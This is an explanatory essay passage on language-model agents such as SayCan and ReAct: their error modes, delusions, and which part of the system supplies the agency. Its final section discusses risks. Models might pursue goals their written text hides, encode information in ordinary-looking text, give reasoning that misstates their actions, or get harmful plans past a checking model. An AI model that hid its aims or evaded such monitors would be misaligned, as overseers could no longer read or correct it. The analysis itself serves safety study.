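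Asking the predictor for a successful player does not always solve this problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a small card game to show why. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds is the best strategy because it always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

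Suppose a predictor learns from players who choose at random. Of 16 such players, eight start with a heart, and four of those win. The other eight start with a diamond, but only two of them choose two more diamonds and win. Four of the six winners therefore started with a heart, so the predictor correctly gives a two-thirds probability that a winner starts with a heart.

An agent that follows these predictions wins two-thirds of its games, compared with three-eighths for the random players. It could win every game by choosing a diamond first, because it would then always choose the other two moves correctly. But its first move reflects the random players' poor chances of completing the sequence. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It makes an agent too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row.

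Retraining the predictor on the agent's own games helps, but a larger model wouldn't, because the predictions about the random players were already perfect. Half of the agent's wins start with a diamond, so after one round of retraining the agent starts with a diamond half the time. Further rounds raise this to two-thirds, then four-fifths, and eventually nearly 100%.

Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in the limit, and demonstrated the effect with small models on simple games. How much the effect matters for a language model in a wrapper is unclear. Good worked examples should reduce the problem because they make it more likely that a competent agent will also choose the later moves.

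### Errors over many steps

Errors compound over a long task, as they did for SayCan's robot. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and any mistake ruins the task, the probability of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the longest task a model can complete with probability $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

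| Success per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | about 693 steps |

People often cite this calculation against language-model agents, since a 95% success rate looks excellent on a test of single actions but is far too low for a task that requires 50. The calculation also partly supports the argument that agency is easy to add once prediction is strong. Raising the success rate per action from 99% to 99.9% barely changes a single-step score, but it makes the feasible tasks ten times as long. A modest improvement in prediction could therefore turn a poor agent into a useful one without any change to the wrapper.

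The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Feedback breaks these assumptions, sometimes in ways that raise the success rate. Suppose the wrapper reports each failed action and the model gets one more try, also with a 95% chance of success. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, and the success rate over 50 steps rises from 8% to 88%.

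That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that errors can be detected and reversed, and that the second try is independent of the first. Inner Monologue used success detectors to catch errors, but an accidental purchase may not be reversible, and a second attempt to lift a block that is too heavy will fail for the same reason as the first.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. If one mistake leaves an imitator lost for the rest of the task, an early mistake wastes more steps than a late one. With a small chance $\varepsilon$ of getting lost at each of $T$ steps, the expected number of wasted steps is roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples that number.

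Sinha and colleagues found a related effect in language models, using a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

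The researchers then rewrote the models' histories. Even when every total in the history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. A model still got credit for adding correctly to a wrong total, so the extra errors were new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

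They call this self-conditioning and suspect that prediction training causes it, because a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a likely continuation. Andreas's mechanism harms the agent here, since careless work in the prompt is evidence of a careless author, just as careful notes are evidence of a careful one. ReAct's repetitive loops may have had a similar cause.

Larger models completed more turns, which fits the argument that better prediction makes better agents, but size alone didn't reduce self-conditioning. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. When models had to do all the additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, managed more than 2,100. Much of this improvement therefore came from reasoning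 and the training behind it, which the argument that agency needs only strong prediction and a loop leaves out.

### The delusion problem

Suppose a model has learned from accounts of people fetching their keys. These people knew where their keys were, so they usually opened the right drawer. The model correctly learns that when someone opens a drawer to get their keys, the keys are probably inside. Then a wrapper lets the model choose the actions, and it picks a drawer without information about where the keys are. The history contains the same words, "open the top drawer", but they are no longer evidence of where the keys are. If the model still treats them as evidence, it will predict that it is about to find the keys, whichever drawer it chose.

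*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls such mistakes delusions. They arise when the people in the training data acted on information that the model doesn't have. The paper's example with five slot machines shows how large the mistake can be. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model trained to predict the expert then has to play without being told which machine is best, so as far as it can tell, each machine has a 20% chance of being the best one.

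Say the model chooses machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the choice as the expert's, it multiplies two probabilities for each possibility. If machine 3 is the best one, the expert would choose it with probability 0.6 and lose with probability 0.25, for a product of 0.15. If one of the other machines is best, the product is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is best is then

$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 4 \times 0.075} \approx 33\%$$

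The loss has made machine 3 look better. An expert would rarely have chosen it unless it was the best machine, and that apparent evidence outweighs the loss. But the model chose it without any such knowledge, so the choice should not count. Leaving it out gives

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 8\%$$

The gap widens if the model keeps choosing machine 3 and losing.

| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability it is best, counting the choices as evidence | Probability it is best, ignoring the choices |
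|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 plays with each method. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it mostly played the wrong machine in two runs, choosing the same bad one 19 times in one of them. With the correction, it had mostly settled on the best machine by the end of each run. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the results.

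In general, let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome. An observer watching the expert should use the first formula below, and an agent choosing for itself should use the second:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the mathematics of causation, marks an action that the agent itself chose. The second formula drops $P(a \mid \theta)$, the term that made a losing machine look good, because an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from having taken them.

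A language model needs a different kind of training to follow the second formula. Ortega and colleagues propose a method they call counterfactual teaching, in which the model picks an action and continues from whatever happens. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done, and training makes the expert's choice more likely. Over many tasks, the model learns that its own past choices carry no information about the hidden fact.

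It resembles an older method, DAgger, in which an expert also corrects the learner in situations the learner has reached. But DAgger was designed for a learner that makes prediction errors in unfamiliar situations, whereas delusions persist even if the model predicts the expert perfectly and has unlimited data.

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond during training, but web text contains only finished records. Ortega and colleagues considered learning the correct policy from such records alone an open problem. Douglas and colleagues later showed that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions also removes delusions, without an expert. The model chose those actions without the hidden information, so they are no longer evidence of it.

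Delusions matter less when observations are clear. If the model opens a drawer and the wrapper reports that it is empty, that report should outweigh any false inference the model drew from having opened it. A single loss on a slot machine is much weaker evidence against such an inference. Wrappers that return quick, unambiguous results therefore reduce the problem to some extent, but natbot did little to reduce it when a page didn't visibly change after a click.

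When Willison asked about Madagascar, the model treated an observation it had invented as evidence for its answer, which may be an example of a delusion in a wrapper. Yao and colleagues had no category for delusions when they sorted ReAct's wrong answers, so it is hard to say how often delusions occurred.

### Cheap to start, costly to make reliable

SayCan provides some of the best evidence for the argument because replacing FLAN with PaLM improved the same robot's performance. ReAct's failure with smaller models is consistent with the argument, which applies only once prediction is strong, but it shows that this condition was hard to meet in 2022.

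The objections are stronger against the claim that a strong predictor will choose what a competent agent would choose. Some of them weaken as prediction improves, because a better model makes fewer mistakes per step, and even a small reduction in mistakes makes much longer tasks possible. But the failures in the card game and the slot machines remain even when prediction is perfect, and self-conditioning didn't shrink as models grew.

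The argument holds for getting an agent started. Given a strong predictor, a short program and a few examples can produce a system that pursues a stated goal and sometimes reaches it. Making that system reliable takes more work, because someone has to provide clear feedback, ways to undo mistakes, or training on the agent's own actions. Reinforcement learning is the main method for that training, so Gwern's original expectation describes how agents became reliable better than how they began.

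A model company can pay once for training that makes agents more reliable and spread the cost over thousands of customers. Each programmer's marginal cost may then be low, even for a fairly reliable agent, but only because they start with more than a text predictor.

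## Who supplied the agency: model, wrapper or designers

When natbot looks for a blue umbrella, GPT-3 picks the commands, a Python script carries them out, and Friedman decided beforehand which commands exist. It isn't obvious which of the three is acting. People have attributed the agency to the designers, the wrapper, a character that the model plays, or the system as a whole. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much changes when someone swaps the model, and partly about what should count as an agent.

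### The designers and the wrapper

The designers arguably supplied the agency, because they made most of the decisions that give an agent its purpose. People supplied every goal in the 2022 systems. Ahn and colleagues wrote each label that SayCan could choose and set the score for "done" by hand. Yao and colleagues gave ReAct three commands for Wikipedia and limited it to seven steps. Friedman told GPT-3 to begin on Google.

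But an employer also sets an employee's goals, limits what they may do and decides when the job is finished, and the employee still acts. The designers also did not decide every action in advance. Yao and colleagues could not have listed beforehand the pages that ReAct would look up, whereas a thermostat's designers know what it will do at every temperature.

The argument for the wrapper starts from the model's lack of memory. Without a loop, PaLM's output "go to sinkbasin 1" is just a line of text, and PaLM can't adjust to what happens, the second half of the working definition of agency, because nothing reports the result to it. The loop can't do much alone either. If a programmer replaced PaLM with a program that picked commands at random, the wrapper would still run and the history would still grow, but nothing in the system would be pursuing the goal.

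### Swapping the parts

If the designers and their wrapper supplied the agency, a different model in the same wrapper should make little difference. If the model supplied it, a different wrapper should make little difference. SayCan allows both comparisons, because Ahn and colleagues tested two language models with and without affordances. These are the shares of instructions that each version planned correctly:

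| | Without affordances | With affordances | Gain from affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 38% | 70% | 32 points |
| PaLM | 67% | 84% | 17 points |
| Gain from PaLM | 29 points | 14 points | |

The best version beat the worst by 46 points, and both the change of model and the addition of affordances contributed. There is no single correct way to divide those points, because each part makes up for some of the other's weaknesses and so adds less when the other has already been improved. If PaLM replaces FLAN first, the model accounts for 29 points and the affordances for 17. If the affordances are added first, they account for 32 and the model for 14. Averaging the two orders gives 21.5 points to the model and 24.5 to the affordances, but that split is an accounting convention rather than a finding about the robot.

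ReAct also depended on both the model and the wrapper. An 8-billion-parameter model did worse in the ReAct wrapper than when it answered directly. Without commands, the setup with the largest PaLM model was just chain-of-thought prompting, which gives the model no results to respond to.

These scores measure competence, and a system can get better at a task without becoming more of an agent. The extreme cases are more informative about agency. If a random program replaces the model, the system pursues no goal, and without the loop, the model can't respond to events. Agency therefore requires both parts and is a property of their combination.

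People at Google built PaLM, so swapping it for another model only swaps one group of designers for another. A defender of the designers could therefore still credit designers with the agency. But people built calculators too, so having human designers can't explain why ReAct seems more like an agent than a calculator does.

### A character that the model plays

In September 2022, the same month as natbot, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed a different answer in an essay called "Simulators", arguing that GPT did not fit any of the types into which earlier writers on AI risk had sorted advanced AI. *Janus' Simulators* lists these types as agents, which pursue a goal without further human intervention; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions.

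On this account, a model trained to predict text is a simulator, and the agents are characters in the text it generates. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks but don't share people's goals. A language model will continue a story about a smuggler or about the police officer chasing him. Prediction training also never involves acting on the model's output and judging the consequences, so it does little to make the model prefer some consequences to others.

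In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea for chatbots. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the user asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it. The chatbot only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without settling on an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well. They argue that a chatbot similarly keeps a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation continues, rather than committing to one.

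They mention in a footnote that a hidden written record of the object would easily fix this. ReAct's thoughts work a little like that record. Once the history contains a sentence about needing to clean the knife, a likely continuation has to fit it, so the wrapper helps keep the character to one plan.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the underlying simulator has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense". A chatbot acts, but not for itself, though it can play a character who acts for themselves. They contrast this stronger sense of agency with the weaker one common in AI research, in which an agent is any software that observes an environment and acts on it in a closed loop. ReAct is an agent in the weaker sense.

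The account explains how one frozen model can pursue opposite goals on successive runs, and it fits Andreas's proposal that models infer an author from the text. It works less well for systems that affect the world. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once a system can use tools such as email. A user who is tricked into sending money loses it even if the system was only playing a swindler.

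They also limited their argument to base models and thought reinforcement learning might blur the line between the simulator and its characters. Their account therefore suits PaLM in ReAct better than it suits models since trained to act. Even for PaLM, the character in the knife game existed only while the model and the wrapper ran together, so this answer is closer to crediting the whole system than it first appears.

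### Beliefs and desires stored as text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explicitly attribute agency to the whole system. They call a language model in a suitable wrapper a "language agent" and compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex. By itself, they say, the model can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. The wrapper adds files that record beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. A sentence in one of these files counts as a desire because the program gives it to the model whenever the system makes a plan.

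In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville. Each resident starts with a written backstory, and the program adds the resident's experiences to a list of memories. GPT-3.5 rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories and writes a plan for the next day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him. By the end of the day, the whole town was discussing his chances.

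ReAct is a simpler version of this design. Its history contains a goal, observations and often a plan, all in one stream of text. SayCan fits less well. Its prompt contains the request and the completed steps, but if it has a belief that the sponge is out of reach, that belief exists only as a low number from a value function, not as a readable sentence.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the role text in a file plays in producing behaviour determines whether it counts as a belief or, as a critic might object, only as a record of one. This seems reasonable if the system acts on the text, which an observer can check only by comparing the text with what the system does.

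### Predicting by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't depend on where beliefs are stored. An observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals and beliefs, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance, and checks whether this works better than alternatives such as predicting from how the system is built. For a thermostat, the stance adds almost nothing, because "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" is no simpler than "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" and is less exact.

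The stance is useful for SayCan. Someone who knows that a person has spilled a drink and the sponge is across the room can predict that the robot will find the sponge, pick it up and bring it over. Predicting this from the robot's construction would require running PaLM on about fifty labels at every step. In the mock kitchen, an observer who expected a sensible plan would have been right about 84% of the time.

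Treating SayCan as an agent that wants things leads to the wrong prediction when the robot drops a can. A person who wanted the can would pick it up again, but SayCan carries on, as anyone who knows how the wrapper works would predict.

An observer who knows that the task needs a clean knife can predict that ReAct will go to the sink before the countertop, and full ReAct did so in the published run. When the model gets stuck in a loop, the observer can predict its behavior better by assuming that it will repeat the pattern in its history. The same is true when the worked examples come from a different chore. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests, success almost vanished under that condition, which an observer who credited the models with a goal and ordinary household knowledge would not have expected.

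Both systems therefore pass Dennett's test in situations their builders prepared for and often fail it elsewhere. If that test is the right one, they are agents to a limited degree.

The test looks only at what a system does, which is one reason to doubt it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock does exactly what something trying to stop the water would do, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

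### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a definition. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They illustrate it with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The chance of reaching the cheese is

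$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.70$$

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (1-p)q + p(1-q) = 0.30$$

so the mouse should choose right. Now suppose the ice gets worse and $p$ falls to 0.25. The two results swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice should choose left, because it will probably slip to the right. A mouse that changes its choice in this way is an agent. One that always chooses right may get just as much cheese on the original ice, but it isn't.

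The answer can depend on whether we count the process that created a system as part of it. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would not adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts to the effects of actions, but the finished policy is frozen and in general is not an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

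Suppose engineers changed SayCan's arm so that "pick up the sponge" pushed the sponge away. The language model would receive no report of this, and the frozen value function would still predict a successful pick. The robot would push the sponge, record the step as complete and drive back to the person with an empty gripper. SayCan does respond to its surroundings, since it looks for a distant sponge before trying to pick it up, but it would not respond to a change in what an action does. If the engineers restarted the reinforcement learning, failed picks would earn no reward and the skill's score would fall.

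ReAct can adapt without retraining. If the household game changed so that only the bath could clean a knife, a command to clean it at the sink would return a message that nothing had happened. That message would be added to the history, and the model might then try somewhere else. A person could also describe the change in ordinary language in the prompt. But in some failed runs the model kept repeating commands, which shows that it doesn't always use such messages, and because Yao and colleagues never changed what a command did, it is unclear how often it would adapt.

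| System | Adapts during a task, with frozen weights | Adapts through training |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | No | The value functions would, but PaLM would not |
| ReAct, prompted | Sometimes, if the result appears in the text | No training on the task |
| ReAct, fine-tuned on successful attempts | Sometimes | Yes, because different attempts would succeed |

A strict reader could still say that ReAct fails, because its policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ is the same function before and after the sink stops working, and only the context $c_t$ has changed. A looser reader could say that the policy has changed, because the history sets it for the rest of the task.

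Kenton and colleagues' method does not settle this. They separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanism variables, which determine how the ordinary ones behave. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that they never define what makes something a mechanism. The same causal model can include mechanism variables or leave them out, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. For example, one researcher could reasonably treat ReAct's history as a mechanism and another could treat it as an ordinary input.

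The boundary of the system also matters. Kenton and colleagues analyse a reinforcement learner with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. A detailed model treats these as two agents with different goals, while a coarser one treats them as a single agent. The question of whether the agency belongs to PaLM, the value functions or SayCan may likewise have a different correct answer at each level of detail. For someone who has to use or supervise a running system, though, adaptation during the task matters more than adaptation through retraining, because retraining comes too late to correct the action in progress.

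### Learning from reward

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. Both learn to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough to make them agents under an older definition from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Butlin's stricter view also requires learning to be sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning how much it helps to reach a goal through what happens next. Reinforcement learning has this sensitivity, but supervised systems, Butlin wrote, only learn better outputs for individual inputs.

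In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) allowed for several forms of agency. He argued that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form, and that those using a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons.

Next-token prediction counts as supervised learning, because training compares each guess with the next token in a document and involves no trying out of actions. On this view, PaLM would therefore not be an agent, and any sensitivity to consequences in ReAct would have to come from the prompt and loop. SayCan would have a surprisingly strong case for agency, since reinforcement learning produced its value functions. However, these only scored the options, and policies trained by imitation moved the arm.

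The two kinds of training are also hard to distinguish. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 attempts that ended in correct answers. That is supervised learning, but keeping only the successes has much the same effect as giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* makes the opposite complaint, arguing that researchers should call a network trained by reinforcement learning a policy, because calling it an agent makes an assumption about which training methods produce agents. Kenton and colleagues' verdict on frozen policies supports this. Successful training is good evidence that a system will pursue a goal, but two networks with identical weights would behave identically whatever their histories, so it seems strange to call only one of them an agent.

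Even so, the view has become more relevant since 2022, because developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to use tools. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada presented reinforcement learning algorithms as the basis for agency in artificial systems. If that is right, language-model systems may have become agents between ReAct and the tool-using models of 2025, even though the loop around them hardly changed.

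*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) doesn't require any particular kind of training. It defines an agent by its ability to model the counterfactual outcomes of its actions, meaning what would happen if it did one thing or another. A language model in a ReAct loop has some of this ability. If the wrapper let it continue after an action, it would write a likely observation, and a different one after a different action. But the wrapper cuts the text off before that point, so ReAct makes no systematic comparison between predicted results. The model might still anticipate results in its thoughts or its internal calculations, which makes ReAct a borderline case.

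Researchers also disagree about whether agency comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) write that AI systems increasingly exercise "some degree of agency", which they describe as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, instead propose a threshold that a system must reach. Degrees suit the 2022 systems better, since a threshold would count some of them as agents and exclude others over small differences, such as whether the wrapper reports a failed grasp.

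In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle question the assumption, shared by most of these definitions, that agency is purely a property of an individual system. natbot lends some support to their objection, since it relied on pages that other people had built with labelled buttons.

### Why the location matters

Where a system's agency comes from affects how easily people can find out what it is trying to do. When the agency comes from a wrapper, the goal is in the prompt, and plans pass from one call to the next as text. A developer can read and change that text. In one household run, ReAct succeeded after a person edited two of its thoughts. Fine-tuning on results favours whatever succeeds, and any goals that emerge are encoded in weights, which nobody can read as they would read text. For this reason, some people concerned about AI risk would rather developers add agency through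 wrappers than through fine-tuning.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument about language agents and reinforcement learning. In their example, researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones but rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A developer can instead tell a language agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and a good language model will not interpret that as flipping them over.

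They think this greatly reduces the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. They start from Carlsmith's estimates, which imply that if people build AGI, there is about a 10% chance that they will lose control of it and that this will cause an existential catastrophe. In their two numerical examples, the rise of language agents lowers this to 1.9% or 0.05%. The examples assume that language agents are easier to align, seek power less often and are easier to stop if they do. All three assumptions rely heavily on the system's goals being the ones in its text, so if the text is misleading, all three reductions are doubtful.

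A capable model might pursue goals that its text doesn't reveal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider this objection, imagining a future GPT-10 that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly promotes its own goals. They reply that the model in a language agent doesn't know that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights also don't change, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by storing the scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

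Their first point no longer describes most agents. Developers now train models on tool use, and a prompt like Browser Use's tells the model directly that it is operating a browser.

The point about memory has gaps too. A model with a stable goal in its weights would not need to write that goal down, because it could work out the next step from the visible history each time. It might also hide information in ordinary-looking text. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a chatbot playing twenty questions could encode its object in the visible conversation. Some wrappers now preserve a model's private reasoning between calls, so the text a developer can read may not be the system's whole memory.

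An agent's written reasoning can be misleading even without a hidden goal. ReAct's last thought before buying banana chips named a different pack from the one it bought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a study by Turpin and colleagues in which a bias in the prompt influenced the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but the models didn't mention it when they explained those answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, because a language agent's prompts would not contain such a bias and GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes when they tried similar prompts. But ReAct's stated choice differed from its purchase even though its shopping prompt contained no deliberate bias.

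They also suggest having a trusted model such as GPT-4 check each plan for danger before the agent acts. This would catch a harmful plan the agent had written down, but could miss one whose steps each looked harmless.

None of this shows that the models in these systems had secret aims, and readable text is still far more useful than none. How much to trust that text depends on the model's training. A base model such as PaLM was not rewarded in training for reaching goals, so its main goal probably came from the prompt. The models that people now put in wrappers are usually trained with reinforcement learning on tasks, which can give a model aims of its own before anyone writes a prompt.
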